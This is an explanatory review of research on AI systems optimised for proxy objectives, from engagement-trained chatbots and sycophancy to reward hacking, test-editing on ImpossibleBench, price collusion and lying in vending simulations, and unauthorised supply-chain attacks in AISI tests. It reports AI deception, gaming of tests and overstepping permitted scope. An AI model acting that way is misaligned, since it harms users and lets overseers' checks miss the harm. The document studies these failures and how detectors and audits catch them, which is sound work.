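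A company can't observe users' tastes, so it has to estimate them from clicks. When Carroll and colleagues did this for the long-horizon recommender, they got 2.05 for the value in the bottom row instead of −1.09. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly but hid most of the damage. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice.

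### Vulnerabilities that nobody labelled

These simulated users were all similar, whereas real people differ in how easily a system can influence them. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, argue that a system can exploit a weakness that no one has told it about. They call a person vulnerable if a lasting or temporary psychological characteristic makes it particularly hard to choose autonomously and with full awareness of the consequences.

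Their main example is a depressed person on a social media platform. She may engage more with posts about sadness and hopelessness, so a program that maximises engagement shows her more of them. The same procedure gives another user increasingly specific taco recipes, which does no harm. The extra posts about sadness may reinforce the depressed user's sense of worthlessness and deepen her depression, while her engagement goes up. The program can do this without any data labelling her as depressed, because it needs only a record of what kept her scrolling.

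The argument needs two premises. The first is that ordinary behavioural data contain traces of psychological states. To support it, Strümke and colleagues can cite a large literature in which researchers predicted depression and several other conditions from social media posts or smartphone data. The second is that these traces are relevant to the system's score in the given setting. For example, poor impulse control matters for purchases inside a game, and the greater appetite for risk that can come with bipolar disorder matters for online gambling.

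Their own review contains an objection to the first premise. Models that predict mental illness from online behaviour often rely on proxies for a diagnosis, and they perform poorly on people outside the original data. These flaws are a good reason to keep the models out of clinics, but they give depressed users little protection from a recommender, which isn't rewarded for correct diagnoses. If it responds to a habit that many depressed people share with some who are merely gloomy, it can do harm without distinguishing between them.

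The same could happen in the cancellation case if the company deleted every customer's age. Suppose people who apologise in messages to the help desk also tend to give up on telephone queues. A model that reads those messages could send apologetic customers to the telephone page, and nobody at the company would have thought to list apologising as a vulnerability. Strümke and colleagues therefore want methods that can establish whether the data contain information about a given vulnerability, whether the model treats vulnerable people differently, and whether it has formed an internal representation of the vulnerability. The last requires access to the model itself. Their argument rests on a review of other people's research and doesn't establish how often recommenders exploit people in this way.

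### Rewarding a chatbot for thumbs-up

The most direct experiment on the question used chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, to please simulated users. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers raised Llama's probability of giving replies that had earned a thumbs-up and lowered its probability of giving replies that had earned a thumbs-down. They repeated this with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

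They chose four settings where they expected trouble:

- **Therapy.** A user describes a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rewards replies that encourage it.
- **Booking.** The chatbot tries to book a ticket and gets an error that the user can't see. Users tend to punish replies that mention the error.
- **Advice.** A user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If he does it, he enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly.
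- **Politics.** A user's question gives away his opinion, and he rewards agreement.

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some replies in the advice setting. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of the harmful option, and many more users chose it. The politics chatbot came to agree with even the most extreme views, an exaggerated case of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. It also learned to raise doubts about taking the trip.

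In those runs every user rewarded the wrong thing, which is unlikely in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Most users, whose backgrounds implied independence, rewarded sound advice. A minority, who came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. The result also held when the groups differed in other ways, without an explicit hint of gullibility in the background.

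Suppose that 98 of 100 users prefer sound advice, 2 prefer encouragement, and each gives one point for the kind of reply she prefers. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 points, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and a rule that tells the users apart earns all 100. That rule gains only 2 points over sound advice for everyone, but training found it. The telephone page that appears mostly to customers over seventy works the same way, since a company would lose business if it showed the page to everyone.

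Standard safety tests often missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran their models through two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. Scores often barely moved even when all the training users had rewarded harm, and when only 2 per cent had, the models scored no differently from the original. Benchmark questions don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the problem harder to detect, because it improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data.

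Filtering the training data worked better, though not reliably. Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was worse at detecting and users would find harder to notice. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter could detect most harmful replies, yet the chatbot still learned to produce some after training only on borderline cases that had passed the filter.

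A model of this kind can also work as a detector, but it needs conversations like those in the training data, and usually only the developer has them. An outsider who doesn't know which users the chatbot singles out has to find them first, which takes a large sample if they make up 2 per cent of users.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not answer the question either. When Williams and colleagues let the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

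### How realistic the simulated users are

Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. But they argue that a few real users probably do reward harmful replies, and that a few are enough to teach a system to give such replies. People like agreement, they rate a reply now although the harm may come months later, and some will reward bad behaviour on purpose. The booking setting doesn't require unusual users, because nobody can mark down an error they can't see.

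That defence is convincing about whether such users exist, but less convincing about how clearly their reactions would show up in the data. A language model playing a gullible user gives consistent feedback in every conversation, whereas real people seldom react at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's AI assistant, reports that only about 0.1 per cent of the assistant's messages received a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. If 2 per cent of users were exploitable and they reacted at the same rate as everyone else, a million messages would yield about 20 hearts from them. A service with hundreds of millions of users could collect plenty, but a small company might never have enough for its model to learn the pattern.

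Williams and colleagues also saw problematic behaviour rise in the Gemma 2 family, including a model with 27 billion parameters, so the main finding doesn't seem to be limited to one small model. When they rewarded the chatbot over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, it did not become significantly more harmful, but they attribute this to unstable training. They did not experiment on real users, which would have been expensive and, in a setting where the chatbot encourages drug use, hard to defend ethically.

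### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later OpenAI accidentally ran something like the missing experiment. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

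The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing reinforcement learning signals. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

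Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

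The trial with users was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal was meant to improve. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trial, and the trial result looks like independent confirmation of the training result. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behavioural problems even when the user figures look good.

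This is good evidence that a feedback loop can go wrong in a deployed product, but weaker evidence that the system pursued its objective against users. OpenAI acknowledged possible risks to mental health but did not measure how many people were harmed. It called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. Neither account shows that the model singled out vulnerable users, as the simulated therapist did. OpenAI did observe that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and a chatbot could use cues in that memory to treat people differently.

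### Training on real users since then

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of user feedback much better, because they varied only the weight it had in training. They trained a small model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, and used its predictions as a reward for a larger chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot, with weights of zero, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. When they released these to randomly chosen users of Meta's assistant, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent with a weight of 0.3.

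Helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. Han and colleagues summarise the result as more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too favourable a description of the version with the 28 per cent rise. Hearts probably conflict with these goals partly because people seldom give one to a refusal, even a correct one, so the heart predictor sometimes penalised correct refusals. But the helpfulness and safety scores came from other trained models, and a lower score doesn't establish that any user was harmed.

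The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When Han and colleagues trained the chatbot too strongly to get hearts, it also began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the chatbot had learned to prompt hearts by saying goodbye. This is a fairly harmless case of reward hacking, but it shows the loop very clearly because the chatbot earned its reward by prompting the reaction rather than by giving a better answer.

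Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That correlation may exist simply because satisfied people both give hearts and come back. A chatbot that gets people to give more hearts won't necessarily leave them more satisfied.

Another team at Meta used reactions more cautiously, though its goal was engagement itself. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of a model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward came from paid annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether a user would write again within ten minutes. They found the reaction data noisy and ended up using only two of the predictions, continued conversation and thumbs-up,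 to help select training examples. They write that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

Users' reactions still shaped the system through repeated testing and retraining. Nie and colleagues compared each new version with a baseline in a seven-day trial on real users. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The next round of training then drew on conversations with the latest version. This process is an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues warned about, running on a service with millions of users.

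The higher engagement figures don't necessarily mean that users were harmed. The characters also got much better at following instructions, from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent, and people may have talked more because the chatbot had improved. Successive versions may also have drawn in users who have trouble stopping. Engagement would rise in either case, and a week is a short time in which to notice that a person has changed.

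## Whether more complex models behave worse

The subscription company will eventually replace its cancellation model with a more complex one. Whether customers should expect worse treatment depends on which of at least six meanings of "complex" applies.

The new model may have more parameters. It may be more flexible, and so able to fit more intricate rules. A rigid model adds a fixed number of points for a customer's age, while a flexible one can learn that age matters only for people on the annual plan who have written to the help desk twice. The company may train the model for longer, or let it choose among thousands of differently worded pages instead of three. If it is a language model, it may write out more reasoning before it picks a page. It may also be more capable, that is, better at a wide range of tasks, whatever the cause.

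The six kinds of complexity tend to increase together, but a company can change one without changing the others. For example, it can train a model for another week without adding parameters. In most comparisons between commercial AI models, the models differ in several of the six and in the safety training meant to prevent harm, so the comparisons can't show which of these caused a difference in behavior. The studies that changed one thing at a time are mostly small simulations.

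### Model size and sudden shifts

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic experiment on how a system's power affects reward hacking. In its four simulations, software drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, sets social distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. In each one, the researchers trained the software to raise a proxy score and used the true score only to judge the result.

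They built nine faulty proxies. Some gave a goal too little weight, some replaced the intended quantity with a different one, and one measured traffic over too small an area. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of many sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True score as networks grew |
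|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No fall |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too lightly | No fall |
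| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Rewards low medical risk, not low cost | Fell without an abrupt shift |

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt falls "phase transitions". At a certain size, the software starts to behave differently, and the proxy score jumps while the true score drops.

The clearest example is a simulated motorway with a slip road. The city wants short journeys, but the software's score is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. To use made-up numbers, suppose nine cars on the motorway drive at 25 metres per second while a tenth merges at 20. The average is 24.5. If the tenth car stops, the other nine can drive at 30, and the average rises to 27. In the simulation, average journey times got much longer because the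 passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

This meets all three conditions for antisocial objective-pursuit, at least among simulated passengers. It also resembles the telephone page for customers over seventy, since the average improves by making a small group worse off. The experiment establishes that the shift happened but not why size mattered. Larger networks may have found the harmful strategy because they trained more effectively. Small networks could probably have represented it too, since stopping a car seems simpler than merging it.

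Two of the five drops in true score are harder to count as harm. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true score fell because it included a penalty for the political backlash from restricting people before hospitals had filled up. Many people would prefer the larger networks' policy. In the insulin simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the treatment cost more, even after counting the savings on emergency visits. Whether a patient is better or worse off therefore depends on whether they can afford the insulin.

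In the four cases where the true score did not fall as networks grew, the proxies were still faulty. In Riverraid, for example, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so the true score rose as well. However, a few networks found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

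The proxy and the true score were positively correlated in most of the cases where the true score fell, so a company can't rule out reward hacking by checking that the two usually rise together. Reward hacking was absent where the correlation was very high, however, and the motorway case, where the correlation was negative, was among the worst.

A larger network can turn a tolerable proxy into a harmful one, but only if the proxy has a fault worth exploiting. The evidence comes from simulations with small networks. One of the motorway networks that Pan and colleagues used as an example of acceptable behaviour had a single layer of four artificial neurons. It would be rash to infer a threshold for a commercial system from these results, but because the change in behaviour was abrupt, a company has good reason not to assume that a pilot with a small model predicts how a large one will behave.

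### Comparing a new model with a trusted one

Because a phase transition gives little warning, Pan and colleagues looked for a way to detect one without the true score. They gave a detector a trusted controller, a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true score, and used the detector to classify other networks as acceptable or problematic.

The detector runs an unfamiliar network through the simulation. At regular intervals, it compares the probabilities the network assigns to its possible actions with those the trusted controller would assign in the same situation. Pan and colleagues measured the gap with two standard formulas, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities are identical. They then took either the mean or the range of the gap over each run.

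The results below give the probability that a detector assigns a higher score to a randomly chosen problematic network than to a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Fault in the proxy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge: wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge: area too small | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge: speed, not journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
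| Bottleneck: wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic: political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did badly on at least one problem. The two based on the mean were little better than guessing in the motorway example. The one based on the range did much better there, but did poorly when the proxy covered too small an area. Someone with a new problem has no obvious way to choose a detector. The percentages are also rough, because each row is based on only 10 to 23 networks, and one of the researchers labelled them as acceptable or problematic.

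A more basic limitation is that the detector measures difference from the trusted controller, so a network that behaves much better also counts as different. The subscription company could run the same past requests through its old and new cancellation models and look at the customers for whom the chosen pages differ most. That would be a sensible way to choose which cases to examine, but someone would still have to find out whether the new pages harm anyone.

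### Longer training, finer control and extra options

Pan and colleagues also varied three things besides network size, each in one simulation. In Riverraid, they trained the software for longer on the proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly. The proxy and the true score rose together at first, then the true score fell. Using larger networks with the same proxy had not caused this fall.

In the traffic simulation, the researchers let the software control acceleration in finer steps. In the epidemic simulation, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the software better information about infections. The true score fell in both simulations, though only slightly in the epidemic one, and the proxy score did not clearly improve. These results are weaker evidence of antisocial objective-pursuit than the motorway case, because harm that does not raise the proxy score fails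 the third condition.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested how the actions available to a model affect its behavior. The researchers gave language models programming tasks with automatic tests that contradicted the written instructions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions implied 2. The models were told to follow the instructions, so they could pass every test only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that treated a test as a special case.

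When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, models could no longer cheat by editing them. This helped most with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on editing, but other ways of cheating remained. Hiding the tests completely reduced cheating to almost nothing but worsened performance on ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues also let the models stop and ask for a person. On one set of tasks, this reduced the cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for its o3. Opus 4.1 improved much less.

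The number of available actions is therefore a poor guide to harm. Being able to edit the tests encourages models to cheat, but models that can ask for help may do that instead. The second result may not apply to a system like the cancellation model. Zhong and colleagues' models asked for help because their instructions mentioned the option, while the cancellation model learns only from points, so it would call a person only if doing so kept accounts open.

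### Flexible credit models and simple pricing programs

Economists have compared simple and sophisticated versions of the learned systems that banks and shops used long before chatbots. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage records to compare traditional statistical models with more flexible machine-learning models. Both kinds of model had the same objective, which was to predict accurately which borrowers would default.

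Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the flexible models. When Fuster and colleagues put the predictions into a simple model of a credit market, interest rates varied more, both between racial groups and within them. This could be because a flexible model can infer a borrower's race from other data even if the bank has deleted it, or because it draws finer distinctions between risky and safe borrowers, which happens to hurt some groups more. Fuster and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the finer distinctions.

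Deleting race more thoroughly would therefore not have helped much. Flexibility seems to have made some people worse off because it served the objective better. This fits the definition of antisocial objective-pursuit if the older model's interest rate is the right baseline, which it might not be for a borrower whom that model had undercharged. The interest rates are also outputs of a market model, not records of what lenders who switched actually charged.

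Pricing programs give an example in the other direction. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated competing firms whose software learned by trial and error which prices brought the most profit. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices. They kept prices high by punishing a rival that undercut them and then gradually returning to the high price.

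Pricing programs that keep prices high profit at customers' expense, and Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that a less sophisticated program can do this more than a sophisticated one. They compared two kinds of program. One learned only from what it earned at the price it had just charged, while the other also worked out what it would have earned at every other price. When neither gave any weight to future profits, the programs that considered the alternatives ended up at competitive prices, while the simpler ones could stay close to the price a monopolist would charge.

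A plausible reason is that the simpler program relies on outdated information. Suppose two shops both charge £10. Either could win nearly all the customers by charging £9, but each shop's program last tried £9 when the other shop was charging £8, so it still has a low profit recorded for that price. Neither program tries £9 again, and both shops go on charging £10. A program that recalculates the profit from every price would cut its price at once, and customers would benefit from the price war.

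In these simulations the firms always pursue profit, so the difference in prices comes from how the programs learn. Greater sophistication can hurt customers by making programs better at punishing undercutting, or help customers by making programs better at learning that undercutting is profitable. A regulator could therefore be making a mistake by approving pricing software because it is simple.

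### More reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes language models less cooperative. In one of its games, each of four players has 100 points and can either keep them or put them into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so each player always earns more by keeping them. But everyone ends with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does.

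Li and Shirado had OpenAI's GPT-4o play this game 100 times in each of several versions. It contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly, and 33 per cent when it had to write out fifteen reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by about 58 per cent. This is the cleanest evidence on reasoning because the model stayed the same.

They then compared models from four companies with versions built to reason at length. The table gives the share of games in which each model cooperated, without and with long reasoning. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game with the same conflict between private and shared gain.

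| Models | Common pot | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but hardly at all for Claude. Thinking for longer therefore does not inevitably cause the collapse seen in the OpenAI and Google pairs. Training may explain part of that collapse, since o1 and GPT-4o are separate models and may differ in other ways. In games where players could pay to punish those who had not cooperated, reasoning had no consistent effect across the companies' models.

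When groups played the common-pot game for ten rounds, groups of four o1 copies earned an average of 740 points and groups of four GPT-4o copies earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and taking a share of everyone else's. That looks like exploitation, though whether it harms anyone depends on whether o1 is compared with a generous partner or with no partner at all. Li and Shirado also gave the models no goal to maximise, whereas a company that deploys a pricing or cancellation system will have given it one.

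Reasoning may also affect whether a system's failures form a pattern, which matters because antisocial objective-pursuit has to be systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

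$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose the subscription company ought to show everyone a plain cancel button, but one customer in ten gets the telephone page instead. We can score the button as 0 and the telephone page as 1. If the software chooses at random on each request, every customer has a 0.1 chance of getting the wrong page. The squared bias is then 0.01, the variance is 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 90 per cent. If the software always sends the same tenth of customers to the telephone page, the variance and the error-incoherence are both zero. The overall error rate is 10 per cent in both cases, but only the second looks like targeting.

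Hägele and colleagues tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter answers to the same question. Larger reasoning budgets, however, slightly reduced that share for most models, so the result doesn't show that telling a model to think more makes it less consistent. Long answers may partly be a sign that a model has lost track of the task.

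Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors on the hardest questions were more erratic, though this trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it steadily.

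These results support the view that many failures of capable AI will look like accidents, but they are much weaker evidence about systems with a badly chosen objective. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks had no meaningful fault, because they did want correct answers. They point out that bias has two sources: the model can depart from its training objective, and that objective can depart from what people intended. A more capable model can reduce the first, along with its variance, but not the second. They worry that the second would come to dominate the error in a system with a badly chosen objective. If so, a more capable cancellation model would send the same people to the telephone page more consistently.

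### Successive commercial models

When people ask whether newer AI behaves worse, most take complexity to mean general capability, which is also the hardest kind of complexity to isolate. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on their harder set of impossible tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. But two newer and more capable Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. On a set of simpler, single-file tasks, GPT-5 cheated 2.9 per cent of the time in the corresponding version.

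The wording of the instructions affected cheating rates more than most differences between models did, so a model's rate is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions it was given. On one version of the simpler tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when Zhong and colleagues gave them loose instructions. With strict instructions to stop and report a faulty test, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 33 per cent. The change in wording did not significantly affect performance on the original tasks.

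A longer series of models has been given the same objective in simulated businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a vending machine business. It e-mails suppliers, checks its money and stock, and instructs a second program to fill the machine and set prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model is told to maximise that balance.

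In a test by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 ended its year with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Andon Labs said Opus 4.6 also took concerning actions more often than earlier models. Inc. reported that the model colluded on prices and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

The next few Claude models did not get steadily worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour from that model, but much lower earnings than its predecessors had. Misconduct returned with a later model, Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it lied to a supplier about a competing offer, and in separate business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 then competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182,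 according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds and broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one.

In this series, profit and misconduct mostly went together. Misconduct may have raised profits, since withholding a refund raises the balance, but snack refunds like the $3.50 one Opus 4.6 had considered are too small to explain a lead of thousands of dollars. Opus 4.8 lost money largely because it was gullible and bargained badly. It sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and agreed to pay suppliers roughly twice the price. Its honesty may have had little to do with its poor results. The broken truces are also ambiguous evidence of harm, because breaking a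 price truce usually benefits customers.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison that seemed to link capability to misconduct more directly. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it security tasks in a simulated environment and recorded whether it attacked software projects it had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope.

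Astra may have completed more attacks than Sol partly because it is far better at this kind of work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test on a well-defended simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. But AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often, so skill at completing attacks may not explain the whole difference. Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

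In its system card for Astra, OpenAI ranked the two models the other way round, calling the new model better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The company had simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

Both rankings can be right. Most of OpenAI's tasks were presumably routine, while AISI used information from earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure. If Astra misbehaves less in ordinary work but more in a rare situation, that situation will barely affect an average over mostly ordinary work. AISI's figures also have weaknesses, since AISI switched off the filters that normally block attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

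Another AISI test measured how often models broke the rules of security exercises to find a hidden answer. The rate did not rise steadily across OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had lower rates, at 9.1 and 7.8 per cent. More capable models can carry out some harmful acts that weaker models would bungle, but these comparisons don't show that greater capability reliably makes a model more inclined to commit them.

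### The missing comparison

None of these studies varied the complexity of a deployed system while holding its objective fixed. Pan and colleagues held the objective fixed in simulations, and Fuster and colleagues did so with records of past loans. Han and colleagues experimented on real users of Meta's assistant but changed the weight on hearts in the objective. Successive versions of ChatGPT or Claude differ in training as well as power, and outsiders seldom know how the objective has changed.

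The subscription company could run the missing study fairly easily. It would train several cancellation models of different sizes on the same records, give each the same reward for an account still open on day 30, and assign customers to them at random. It would compare how long customers waited and how many paid for months they hadn't wanted. It would need more than two sizes because, if behaviour changes abruptly at some size, two models on the same side of that threshold could treat customers identically.

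## Behavioural testing from outside

The subscription company can run that experiment because it controls the model. An outsider can only open accounts as a customer would, ask to cancel them and record what happens. This method comes from audit studies, which government economists developed to detect racial discrimination in housing, for instance by sending white and black testers with similar stories to ask the same landlord about the same flat. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) adapted the idea to internet platforms.

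### The steps of an audit

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits and concluded that a successful audit needs a system that affects the public, a suspected behaviour, a convincing baseline and a way to measure the behaviour. For the cancellation page, the suspected behaviour is obstructing users who try to cancel.

The auditor starts with a criterion precise enough to test a page against. Suppose a regulator requires cancelling a service to be as easy as joining it. The auditor takes this to mean that a customer who joined online can finish cancelling online, in at most twice the time it took her to join.

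Next the auditor chooses situations. The model uses a customer's age, plan, device and past dealings with the help desk, so 400 new accounts on the cheapest plan, all opened on one laptop, would test only a small corner of its rule. She spreads the accounts over plans, devices and ages, and has some of them write to the help desk in the weeks before. (To find out whether age itself changes the page, she would need accounts that differ in nothing else.)

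The auditor fixes the scoring rule before testing cancellation on any account. Bandy warns that auditors can almost always find a measure that makes a system look bad, and companies can find one that makes it look fair. The rule has to cover awkward cases, such as a page with a working cancel link in tiny type below the telephone number. Two people should score the same screen recordings separately and compare results. When Bandy and a second coder each sorted 12 audits by type of harm, their agreement was only 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They discussed the discrepancies, revised the scheme and agreed completely on another 12.

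One failed cancellation is weak evidence, because the server may have lost the request. The auditor therefore needs many trials, and she has to run them close together because the company retrains the model every month. She also needs a baseline, and for each account she can use the time it took her to sign up.

Suppose 120 of the 400 accounts fail the criterion. The observed rate $\hat p$ is 30 per cent, but another 400 accounts would give a slightly different figure. A standard formula for the range of plausible rates is

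$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The result is 26 to 35 per cent.

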